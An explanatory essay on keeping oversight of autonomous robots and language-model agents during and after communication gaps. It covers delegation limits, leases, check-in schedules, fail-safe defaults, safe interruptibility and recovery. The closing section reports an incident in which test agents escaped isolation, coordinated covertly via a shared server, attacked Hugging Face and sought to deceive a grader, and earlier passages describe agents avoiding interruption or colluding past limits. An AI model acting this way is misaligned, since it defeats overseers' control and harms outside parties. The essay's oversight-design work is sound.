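Zhou and Hunt suggest combining their approach with Zhu and colleagues'. After the centre releases a region, the agents there could build their own hierarchy, led by a brain, and use it until contact returns. The region would then have two leaders, the brain and the original centre, so the designer has to decide beforehand which one gives up control. If the leader with more agents always took charge, a brain with 30 robots would take over a base station that had only five left.

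## Setting limits before contact ends

Agents about to lose contact may have slightly different goals from the centre. For example, a robot rewarded for every metre of tunnel it maps may drive further than is sensible. The centre won't see how far it drives, but can set a distance limit beforehand.

### How much freedom to give

Economists call this the delegation problem. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with solving its simplest version in 1977. Suppose the right distance for a robot to drive into a tunnel depends on the state of the roof, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 kilometre. The robot can judge the roof when it gets there, but the centre can't. The robot always prefers to drive b kilometres further than is right. The centre's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

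If the centre gives one fixed order, its best choice is 0.5 kilometres, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. If it gives the robot full freedom, the robot always goes b too far and the loss is b². The centre can also set a cap, c. The robot then drives as far as it likes up to c, and the average loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

The first term covers cases where the robot stops before the cap, and the second covers cases where the cap stops it. As the cap c rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². The loss is therefore lowest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

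| Bias, b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.1, most of the benefit comes from letting the robot use what it sees, and the cap adds little. At 0.4, a free robot does much worse than one that follows a fixed order, but a capped robot does slightly better than the one following the order. At 0.5, the robot would drive to the cap whatever the state of the roof, so letting it choose has no benefit.

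The best cap sometimes stops the robot too early. With a bias of 0.1, the cap applies whenever the right distance is over 0.8 kilometres. If the right distance is 0.95, the robot stops at the cap of 0.9. The centre accepts this because 0.9 is the average right distance in the cases where the cap applies.

The centre rarely knows an agent's bias. If it sets a cap of 0.9 for a robot whose bias is really 0.3, the loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the best cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is about 0.78, a little stricter than the cap for the average bias, because large biases do disproportionate damage. The centre could instead offer a choice of limits and hope that each agent's pick reveals its bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that this doesn't help if the centre dislikes large errors strongly enough, in which case it should give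 every agent the same cap.

### When a cap is the wrong limit

Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that the centre does best to permit a continuous range of actions when the agent's preferences are close enough to its own. Otherwise, the centre may do better by forbidding some actions in the middle of the range.

Suppose the roof is equally likely to be sound, in which case the robot should drive 1 kilometre, or about to collapse, in which case it shouldn't enter. The robot's bias is 0.4. If it may drive any distance up to 1 kilometre, it drives 400 metres under the collapsing roof, and the average loss is 0.08. If it may only stay out or drive the full kilometre, it stays out of the dangerous tunnel, because the 0.4 kilometres it would like to drive is closer to 0 than to 1. It still drives the full distance in the sound tunnel, so the loss is zero. Anesi and Seidmann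 (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, prove that such gaps between permitted choices are usual when only a limited number of situations can arise. They compare the gaps to instructions that stop a jury from compromising on a lesser charge when the evidence for it is missing.

Gaps can also encourage an agent to find out more before it acts. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to make an effort to learn the right action. A robot with a bias of 0.1 that hasn't inspected the roof would choose 0.6 kilometres, its best guess plus its bias. If the centre forbids distances around 0.6, staying ignorant becomes less attractive and the robot has more reason to inspect the roof. When the bias is small, the best set of permitted actions has both a cap and such a gap.

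All these results assume that the agent can't exceed its limit and that its actions lie on a single scale. A language-model agent allowed to spend up to $1,000 might still spend it on the wrong thing, so the centre also has to limit who the agent can pay and what it can buy.

Limits on single agents don't cap the group's total, as the earlier example of ten $2,000 payments to one supplier shows. Agents also can't check a shared total while out of contact, so if the group may spend $10,000, the centre has to divide that sum before they leave, for example into ten allowances of $1,000. An agent that meets a bill for $1,500 then has to wait even if the others have spent nothing. The centre can reduce these delays by giving larger allowances to the agents most likely to need them, as long as the total stays at $10,000.

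### Whether to collect reports before the agents leave

In the last exchange before an autonomous phase, the agents can report to the centre and let it fix their plans, or they can talk to one another and plan for themselves. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compare these two arrangements for a company with two divisions. Each division loses money if its decision doesn't suit local conditions or doesn't match the other division's decision. Each manager knows only their own division's conditions and gives its profits a weight λ between 0.5 (valuing both divisions equally) and 1 (valuing only their own). Headquarters values both equally but depends on the managers' reports, which it can't check.

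The managers have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose local conditions call for a decision of 10 in one division and, on average, 0 in the other, and a mismatch between the two decisions matters as much as a poor fit with local conditions. If headquarters believed an honest report of 10, it would compromise and choose 6 for the first division and 4 for the second. A manager of the first division who cares only about that division would like headquarters to believe 15. If a mismatch matters four times as much as a poor fit, headquarters compromises more, and the manager would like it to believe 18. Headquarters knows this and discounts what it hears, so managers can convey only vague information.

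When the managers talk to each other instead, they exaggerate more, but the exaggeration shrinks as coordination becomes more important. The same manager would want the other to believe 30 in the first case and 22.5 in the second. Each manager pays more attention to the other when a mismatch would hurt them both, so each has less need to exaggerate.

The table, calculated from Alonso and colleagues' formulas, shows the loss beyond what an unbiased, fully informed headquarters would incur. The local conditions have a combined variance of 1.

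| Weight on own division, λ | Importance of matching | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.0214 | 0.0196 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.0249 | 0.0246 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0232 | 0.0148 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0600 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0683 | 0.0961 |

Alonso and colleagues prove that the managers should decide whenever λ is above 0.5 but no more than 17/28 (about 0.61), however important it is that their decisions match. Their advantage over headquarters can be tiny, as the second row shows. Headquarters does much better than selfish managers when decisions have to match, but even selfish managers should decide for themselves when matching hardly matters.

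Better radios wouldn't remove the problem, because the managers' aims distort the reports. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) makes this point about companies, where communication has become very cheap. The result also depends on nobody being able to check the reports. If the centre can compare a robot's report with its camera images, the robot has less room to exaggerate, and agents that share a single reward have no reason to exaggerate.

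### Permissions that run out

A centre that has lost contact with an agent can't send it a message to withdraw a permission. The centre can grant the permission beforehand as a lease, which expires at a set time unless the centre renews it.

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that a central server give a lease to each computer that keeps a copy of a file, guaranteeing that the copy stays valid for a set time. If the server needs to change the file and can't reach one of those computers, it waits until that computer's lease expires. A crash or a lost message then delays the change but doesn't cause an error, and short leases keep the delay short. A centre could likewise give a lease to a robot carrying a group's only explosive charge. If it lost contact with the robot, it would wait for the lease to expire before telling another robot to prepare the same site.

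Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers computers that stop or lose contact, but not ones that ignore the time limit. An agent can also exceed the limit by accident. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that confirms it holds a lease, then pauses while the computer frees unused memory. The lease expires during the pause. When the program resumes, it doesn't detect this and changes a file that may by then belong to another program. A language-model agent could do the same if it checked its permission, waited ten minutes for a reply from its model, and then made a payment.

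Something outside the agent therefore has to enforce the lease. A payment system can refuse an agent's requests after 14:00, and a separate circuit with its own timer can cut the power to a robot's drill. The agent must not be able to change the time or issue itself a new permission. An agent with an administrator's password to the payment system is bound by the lease only if it chooses to comply.

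Databases often enforce leases with fencing tokens, which are numbers that increase each time someone receives the lease. In an example from the documentation of Hazelcast, a data storage system, one program receives the lease with number 1, pauses for too long and loses it. A second program receives the lease with a higher number and writes to an outside service with that number. When the first program resumes and tries to write with number 1, the service refuses because the number is lower. The documentation of etcd, another such system, recommends the same check because delays and clock errors can make a lease expire without its holder detecting it.

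A token protects against an old holder only after the service has received a higher number. If the centre withdraws a permission and gives it to nobody else, the old holder's number is still the highest, and a late request gets through. A service that limits unsupervised work should therefore check the expiry time as well as the number.

### Clocks and stopping time

An agent may remain active after its lease ends. Suppose a drone with a ten-minute lease needs 40 seconds to break off and land, and its timer may run up to two seconds slow over the ten minutes. It may be in the air for 10 minutes and 42 seconds, and at 15 metres per second it could cover 630 metres after the lease was supposed to end. If the drone must be on the ground within ten minutes, the lease can last at most 9 minutes and 18 seconds.

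A delayed renewal message can add to this. If a renewal takes 30 seconds to arrive and the drone starts its timer on arrival, it stops 30 seconds later than the centre expects. The drone can avoid this by counting from when it requested the renewal, since the centre can't have granted it earlier.

The centre's own timer also matters when the centre needs to pass the permission to another agent. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* explains the rule for databases in which a leader holds a lease from the other machines. The leader's timer must show that the lease has expired before any other machine's timer does, or two leaders may act at once. This works only if designers know how inaccurate the timers can be. In the drone example, the centre should wait at least 10 minutes and 42 seconds, plus a little more for the error in its own clock, before it sends another drone through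 the same airspace.

Leases also let an enemy ground every drone by jamming the renewals for long enough. Longer leases make this harder but leave a faulty drone in the air for longer. An enemy might also record a renewal and replay it later, so the centre should sign and number each one.

### How often to check in

The length of a lease depends on how often agents can make contact. Suppose each contact costs K points, for example because it takes time and may reveal the agents' positions. Between contacts, the agents' plans and maps drift away from the centre's. The resulting loss grows steadily, so that t hours after the last contact the group is losing at points an hour, where a is the rate of growth. Over an interval of T hours, the drift costs aT²/2 in total, or aT/2 an hour on average. The average cost per hour is therefore

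K/T + aT/2

The first term falls and the second rises as the interval gets longer. The sum is lowest when K/T² = a/2, so the best interval is T = √(2K/a). With K = 8 and a = 1, this gives √16 = 4 hours.

| Hours between contacts | Contact, per hour | Drift, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The designer doesn't need precise figures, because an interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only a quarter. An estimate of K that is four times too high doubles the interval, so it also raises the total by a quarter.

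However, averages are a poor guide to irreversible harm. Suppose a faulty agent could cause irreversible loss at 5 points an hour, and the centre can accept a loss of at most 10 points. The interval then must not exceed 2 hours, even though a 4-hour interval has the lowest average cost. Shortening the interval to 2 hours raises the average cost from 4 to 5 points an hour. If the agents need six minutes to stop, the lease has to end after 1 hour and 54 minutes.

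The limit applies to the whole group. If 20 agents could each cause a loss of 5 points an hour at the same time, the group could lose 100 points an hour and reach the limit in six minutes. The centre could shorten the interval, send fewer agents, or remove the permissions that allow such losses.

This calculation also assumes that harm builds up gradually. An agent that can transfer all of a company's money in one request can do so a second after a check-in, however short the interval between check-ins. To prevent that, the centre has to limit the size of the transfer or keep the final approval.

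If the lease is enforced, missed contacts affect efficiency more than safety, because an agent that fails to renew has to stop. If each attempt to renew fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that tries once before its lease expires will have to stop 30% of the time. With three attempts, this falls to 2.7%. The agent should therefore start trying well before the lease expires, although each attempt may reveal its position.

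### Counting actions instead of hours

Language-model agents can do a lot in an hour, so limiting the number of actions they take may be more useful than limiting their time. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Osogami argues that developers can identify and remove single harmful actions, but can't be sure about sequences of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised for a goal.

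Under the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take up to T actions in a row only after experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk. For example, an agent that has worked safely in runs of 99 actions may try runs of 100. The agent's software can count its own actions, so this limit, unlike many other safety measures, doesn't require anyone to observe the state of the world.

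The weak point is the step from T − 1 to T. An agent might need exactly 100 actions to gain access to something it shouldn't have, so shorter runs would not reveal the problem. Osogami also notes that an agent could behave well until a set date. Even an honest record is weak evidence about rare events. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 30 incidents in the next 10,000 runs.

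Agents can also get around individual limits by working together. If ten agents may each take 100 actions and can leave notes for one another, they can carry out a plan of 1,000 actions. The centre should therefore count all the actions taken for a job and keep the counter where the agents can't reset it.

### Planned meetings

Robots that can't rely on a radio link can arrange to meet. In *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks*, Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) divide robots into small, overlapping teams. The members of a team exchange information whenever all of them are at the same meeting point, then return to their own tasks. Because the teams overlap, information can eventually reach every robot.

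An earlier paper, *Simultaneous Intermittent Communication Control and Path Optimization in Networks of Mobile Robots* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2016), gives an example with five robots. Robots 1 and 2 form one team, and robots 2 and 3 form another. If robot 3 finds a survivor, it tells robot 2 at their next meeting, and robot 2 tells robot 1 at theirs. If each team meets once an hour, the news may take up to two hours.

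In the 2017 method, the robots first settle the order of the meetings and then choose places that keep their journeys short. They do this without a central planner and without having to move in step. Kantaros and colleagues prove that the teams keep meeting throughout the mission, and they tested the method in simulations.

That guarantee sets no deadline. A team that meets after one hour, then after ten, then after a hundred still satisfies it. Kantaros and Zavlanos mention an alternative that reconnects the whole network within a fixed time, but the computing power it needs grows with the number of robots. An overseer needs a deadline, so a lease should end the robots' work if a meeting is too late, even where a fixed schedule is impractical.

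Meetings also need a rule for robots that don't turn up. If a team can exchange information only when every member is present, one broken robot could leave the rest waiting forever. The rule might be to wait ten minutes, exchange information without the missing robot, and report its absence at the next meeting.

Robots can also make contact when they have something to report. *Multi-Robot Data Gathering Under Buffer Constraints and Intermittent Communication* (Guo and Zavlanos, 2017) describes a system in which source robots collect data, and relay robots meet them and send the data to a centre over a long-range link. Each robot can store only a limited amount, so it has to pass its data on before its memory is full. Guo and Zavlanos point out that storage is now cheap and that a designer can set the limit artificially low to make robots report more often. For example, a robot that collects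 five units an hour and can hold ten has to meet a relay at least every two hours.

But a robot that collects nothing never fills its memory, so the limit would never bring it back, even if it were stuck or doing something it shouldn't. A limit on stored data works as a limit on time only when the robot collects data at a steady rate.

### Returning to contact underground

*ACHORD* (Saboia, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combined such a limit with a network the robots built themselves. Team CoSTAR, which included researchers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used the system in the final of the Subterranean Challenge.

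Each robot could carry up to six small radios and drop them as relays. It measured its signal to every other radio. When the weakest link on its best route to the base station became too poor, it prepared to drop a radio, and could drive back a little way to find a better spot. It preferred dry, flat ground and junctions. The robots shared their plans for dropping radios so that two of them didn't cover the same place.

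The robots also kept a map of where the signal was strong. When a robot had more than 300 kilobytes of important data that the base hadn't confirmed receiving, it stopped exploring and drove to the nearest place with a strong signal. It resumed exploring once the amount fell below 200 kilobytes, even if it hadn't arrived yet. If the amount hadn't fallen after 60 seconds there, the network was probably congested, and the robot moved to a place with a strong signal closer to the base. The gap between 300 and 200 keeps a robot from repeatedly turning round, as the margins do in Zhou and Hunt's switching rule.

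Saboia and colleagues tested the system in a limestone mine in Kentucky and on the three days of the final:

| | Mine | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring time (minutes) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Robots | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Radios dropped | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Longest time a robot couldn't send data to the base (seconds) | 813 | 49 | 1,058 | 98 |
| Time in contact, best-connected robot (minutes) | 16 | 14 | 20 | 47 |

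On the second day, one robot couldn't send data for almost 18 minutes of a 30-minute run. In the mine, even the best-connected robot was in contact for only about a quarter of the hour. The robots had to leave the network to explore beyond it, so long gaps don't mean the system failed. But a supervisor who needed to stop a robot within five minutes couldn't have relied on this system.

The rule responds to the data a robot needs to send but not to orders waiting for it at the base. A robot with little to report could stay out of range and miss a stop order, so a designer who cares about oversight should also limit how long it can stay away. Robots also need a way to report when they can't move. In one case, a robot got stuck out of range, and another robot that came near carried its data back.

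Reconnecting can also create problems. On the first day, the robots had to deliver their most important messages in order, and large backlogs remained even after the robots regained contact. Saboia and colleagues dropped this requirement for the second day and saw much smaller backlogs, though that day also had fewer robots and more relays. ACHORD sends urgent messages, such as collision warnings, by a separate method. Stop orders should have the same priority, or they could be delayed behind several minutes of map data.

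Saboia and colleagues found that robots can go for long periods without contact if they can reliably decide for themselves when to return, and that they can be simpler if a wide network lets the supervisor step in. They didn't run the same mission with and without the return rule, so the results don't show how much it helped.

### What to do when the link fails

Every agent needs a default action for when it loses contact unexpectedly or its lease runs out. The right choice depends on what could go wrong where the agent is:

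| Default | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can wait safely, like a robot in an empty corridor | Stopping does harm, as with a drone over a crowd or a half-finished change to a database |
| Return | The way back is clear and the agent has enough power | Many agents use the same route, or an enemy can follow them to the base |
| Continue | The task is harmless and easy to undo, like mapping | The plan may be out of date or the agent may be faulty |
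| Finish only approved tasks | Stopping halfway is worse than finishing, and conditions change slowly | Conditions have changed since the centre gave its approval |

Designers have to define "stop" as something the agent can do safely. A language-model agent moving customer records between two databases should work in small batches and stop at the end of one, or restore the records to where they were, rather than stop with half of them in each database. A drone can't stop in the air for long, so its designer has to choose where it will land.

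An agent that is supposed to return has to start back in time. If a drone is 20 minutes from home and has 25 minutes of battery left, it can wait at most five minutes for the link to come back. If the link often drops for a few seconds, the drone should wait a little before it turns round, or it will waste much of its battery on needless trips back. Drones that return together also need different heights or routes.

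Finishing approved tasks after contact ends can be dangerous because approvals go out of date. An operator may approve a strike on a parked vehicle, and 20 minutes later a family may be standing beside it. Each approval should have its own expiry time and conditions that the agent can check, such as "only if nobody is within 100 metres". If the agent can't check the conditions, it shouldn't act.

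Agents can combine these defaults. A search robot might continue mapping for ten minutes, then drive back to the last place it had contact, and stop there if it still hears nothing. If the other agents and the centre know this sequence, they can work out roughly where the robot is without a message, which partly makes up for the centre's loss of visibility.

Losing contact should never give an agent more freedom. If robots may drive 0.9 kilometres while in contact with the centre and 1 kilometre when out of contact, a robot that prefers longer distances has a reason to break contact by driving behind a hill. Similarly, a language-model agent that needs approval for a purchase but may buy on its own if nobody answers could learn to ask at night, when a reply is less likely.

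Some rules already require particular defaults. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. Its first version, from 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version requires developers to test that weapons complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise end it or ask the operator again. These limits on time and area matter because an operator's earlier selection may be wrong by the time the weapon attacks.

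Civil rules focus more on protecting people nearby. The European Union's product rules of 2019 require some classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost control link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. The manufacturer can choose whether the drone lands or returns. Regulators revise such rules, so a designer has to check the version in force before choosing a default.

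## Regaining oversight after an autonomous phase

When robots come back into radio range, the centre can send them orders again, but it doesn't yet know what they did while they were away, and it may not even know whether they are its own robots. Recovery takes several steps, and their order matters. For example, restarting the robots before copying their records may erase the only evidence of what went wrong.

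### Proving who is there

An enemy could pose as the centre or as a returning robot, so each side should make the other prove its identity. The centre sends a new random number, the robot signs it with a secret key, and the centre checks the signature. The robot then tests the centre in the same way. Because the number is new each time, an enemy can't reuse a recorded signature.

A signature proves only that the sender has the key. A captured robot still has its key, and a language-model agent with a valid key may have read malicious instructions while it was away. The centre should therefore accept the agent's identity but not yet trust its reports. Staff can test the procedure by replaying an old answer and trying a withdrawn key, both of which should fail. They should also count the agents. If ten robots left and only nine have identified themselves, the recovery isn't complete, and if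 eleven have, someone has probably copied a key.

### Pausing or continuing

The centre then has to decide whether to pause the agents while it checks them. Suppose the check takes half an hour, and pausing a robot for that long loses 5 points. If there is a 2% chance that the robot is faulty, and a faulty robot would do 1,000 points of damage in half an hour, letting it continue loses 20 points on average, so it should pause. If a fault could do only 100 points of damage, continuing loses only 2 points on average, so the robot can carry on. The centre can also suspend the riskier permissions and let harmless work continue.

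A pause order may not stop everything, because an agent may have started other programs, or passed work to agents that the centre doesn't know about. An agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence, so the centre should check something the agent can't fake, such as the requests arriving at a payment system.

### Interruptions that agents learn from

Agents that learn from experience may learn to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Suppose sorting earns 8 points, carrying earns 10, and a trip that ends early earns 2. If the person ends half the trips, going outside earns an average of 6, and a robot that can't predict the rain will learn to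 stay indoors.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how valuable action a is in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a new figure:

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, x) for any action x)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the robot takes there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. With no discount, Sarsa assigns going outside a value of 6, because its estimate includes the interrupted trips. Q-learning assigns it 10, because carrying boxes is still the best action outside, even if the person often prevents it.

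Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. In their model, an interruption replaces the agent's choice with probability θ × I(h), where I(h) reflects whether the history so far calls for an interruption. Over time, θ can rise towards 1, so the operator can eventually interrupt almost whenever necessary. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change to Sarsa fixes this. They also show how to build safe interruptibility into an ideal learner that no real computer could run.

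The Q-learning proof assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent keeps revisiting them, and that it gets enough uninterrupted steps to keep trying every action. The result is about the long run, so an agent may still avoid interruptions while it is learning. An agent that plans as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to disable its off switch, but also none to protect it.

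Agents can also learn from one another's interruptions. Suppose two robots each earn 10 points if they lift a beam together, and a robot that lifts alone loses 5. The operator stops robot B in 80% of rounds. Robot A sees only its own actions and rewards, and for A, lifting earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average. The operator has never interrupted A, but A still learns not to lift, even in rounds when B is free to help.

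*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem. Its definition of safe interruptibility requires that interruptions neither stop the agents from exploring every action nor change how they update their estimates. The paper proves that agents can meet both conditions if each sees what the others do and uses a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning. In the beam example, A would then keep separate estimates of 10 for lifting together and −5 for lifting alone, and interruptions would change only how often it saw each result.

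The same rule isn't enough for agents that see only their own actions, as the example shows. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these agents can still meet the conditions if they get a signal whenever an interruption occurs and discard what they observed in those rounds. But the remaining rounds have to be typical. If the operator always stops B on icy ground, A will learn nothing about ice. Giving the signal to the program that trains the agents would be safer, because an agent that receives it directly might use it to predict when the operator will step in.

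### Securing the records

Before anyone repairs or restarts an agent, the centre should copy the agent's records to storage that the agents can't reach. It should also compute a short fingerprint of each copy, so that later changes are easy to detect. Restarting an agent can erase its memory, and a robot with little storage may overwrite old entries within hours. People making repairs can also destroy evidence, for example by deleting a file they consider harmful.

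An exact copy of an agent's log may still be incomplete, because the agent may not have recorded everything. The centre can check for gaps using records that the agents don't control. For example, it could pick 50 payments at random from the bank's records and look for each one in the agents' logs. If all 50 are there, the centre can be 95% confident that the logs are missing no more than about 6% of payments.

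### Two claims to one task

Once the centre has the records, it has to combine them into one account. Suppose robots A and B lose contact with each other and with the centre, and both claim the task of searching a pump room. A recorded its claim at 14:03 and B at 14:05, each by its own clock. If the clocks can differ by five minutes, the centre can't tell from these times which robot made its claim first.

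Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in 1988, record what each agent could have known at each point, rather than the time. Every agent keeps one counter for itself and one for each of the others. It adds 1 to its own counter whenever it does something, and attaches all the counters to every message it sends. An agent that receives a message keeps the higher of the two values for each counter, then adds 1 to its own.

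| Event | A's counter | B's counter |
|---|---|---|
| The robots lose contact | 0 | 0 |
| A claims the pump room | 1 | 0 |
| B claims the pump room | 0 | 1 |

One event came before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. A's claim has the higher first counter and B's has the higher second counter, so neither came first in this sense, and neither robot could have known about the other's claim when it made its own.

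If A had told B about its claim before B made its own, B's counters would have changed to 1 and 1 when it received the message, and to 1 and 2 when it claimed the task. A's claim, at 1 and 0, would then have come first, and B would have claimed a task it knew was taken.

Vector clocks can detect the conflict but can't settle it. A rule might give the room to the robot with the lower serial number, or to the one that has searched more of it. If the choice matters and no rule fits, a person should decide, for instance when both robots have placed explosives in the room. The counters also have to be reliable. A robot that restarts from an old backup may reuse the same numbers for different events, and a dishonest one can make them up.

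### What a program can merge

Some records never conflict. If robot A has searched rooms 1 and 2 and robot B has searched rooms 2 and 3, the group has searched rooms 1, 2 and 3. In 2011, Marc Shapiro and colleagues described a family of such records, called conflict-free replicated data types. Merging them gives the same result in any order, even if a program merges the same record twice. Totals can work this way too, if each robot counts only the survivors it has found itself. If A has found two and B three, the total is five however often they exchange the figures.

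Deletions are harder to merge than additions. *Dynamo* (DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues, 2007) describes the system Amazon used for shopping carts. When two versions of a cart had diverged, the system combined them without losing any item the customer had added, but an item the customer had deleted from one version could come back from the other.

Merging can also reveal that agents overspent a shared budget while apart. A program can add up the payments correctly, but it can't undo the overspending. Some systems avoid conflicts by keeping the entry with the later timestamp, which is risky because it silently discards the other.

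To test a merge, staff can run it on two machines, with the records in a different order on each, and compare the results. The program should also give them a list of the conflicts it couldn't settle, with a person responsible for each.

The records may be wrong even if every copy then agrees. If B's heat camera was broken, all the merged maps may show the pump room as empty while a survivor is inside. Merging can also make weak evidence look strong. With the same odds as in the first beam example, two independent reports of a survivor raise the probability to 94%, but if B only repeated what A had told it, the probability is still 80%. The centre can tell independent reports from repeated ones only if each report includes its original source, and it may have to send another robot to look.

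### Finding what can't be undone

An agent's log records what it did but often not what happened next. It might record an order for a pump, for example, but not whether the supplier has shipped it. The centre should list every system and person the agents had permission to affect and check each one directly. It should start with effects that will soon become permanent. If the supplier accepts cancellations until 17:00, the pump order is more urgent than a larger payment that the bank can still reverse next week.

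Some harm is permanent as soon as it happens. Nobody can make a person forget a private message, and a stolen file may already have been copied many times. The centre can only limit the consequences, by warning the people affected or changing any passwords the file contained. This step is complete when the centre has confirmed each effect with someone outside the group and recorded it as reversed, compensated for or accepted as permanent.

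### Old permissions and new ones

The centre should withdraw every permission the agents held and issue new ones only for work it still wants done. If it renews an old permission instead, which is quicker, anyone who copied the old key can keep using it. Agents may also have created their own accounts, so withdrawing only the permissions on the centre's list can leave those accounts working. Staff should try the old keys on each system to confirm that they fail.

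### A supervisor who has been away

A supervisor who has just returned makes slower and worse decisions than one who has been following events. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people who used an expert system to make navigation decisions. When the system failed, people who had relied on it fully took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from making decisions to watching a machine make them.

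Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers who take over from an automated car. In a review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of these studies used emergencies, but Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) gave drivers in a simulator as much time as they wanted. The median was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading, and the slowest took about 26 seconds.

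People can take over from an automated system before they are able to control it well. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Each driver had only one car to control and could see the road. A supervisor of ten robots in a tunnel has more to catch up on and will probably need longer.

The centre should therefore take back coordination authority in stages. At first, the agents can follow their existing plan while the supervisor reads a summary of what has changed. The supervisor then approves or rejects the agents' proposals, and later assigns tasks in one area at a time. Before each stage, someone can hide the screen and ask the supervisor where the agents are, what they are doing and what they will do next. If the answers are wrong, the supervisor needs more time. Agents that the centre has paused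 can also regain their freedom gradually, starting with work that is easy to reverse.

### OpenAI's first recovery

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into one of its own servers. It repaired the damage and restarted the tests. Within a week, agents in the new tests were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The tests used ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In its *Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. Each agent worked in its own computing environment with no direct internet access. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal server, where they could leave files for others to find, and many used the same login.

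On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

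The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a new server without the weakness the agents had used. However, the managers in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or didn't recognise its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July.

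Containment failed in less than two days. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July. Three attempts to get out had failed on 6 July, but this was weak evidence that the repair had worked, because thousands of agents could keep trying for days. Agents also set up a new message board on 8 July, using the names of folders instead of files. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents during the weeks when the first board existed, so removing the old messages with a new server could not remove what the model had learned.

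### How the group organised itself

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

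Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that a program would read their records and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about this program. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

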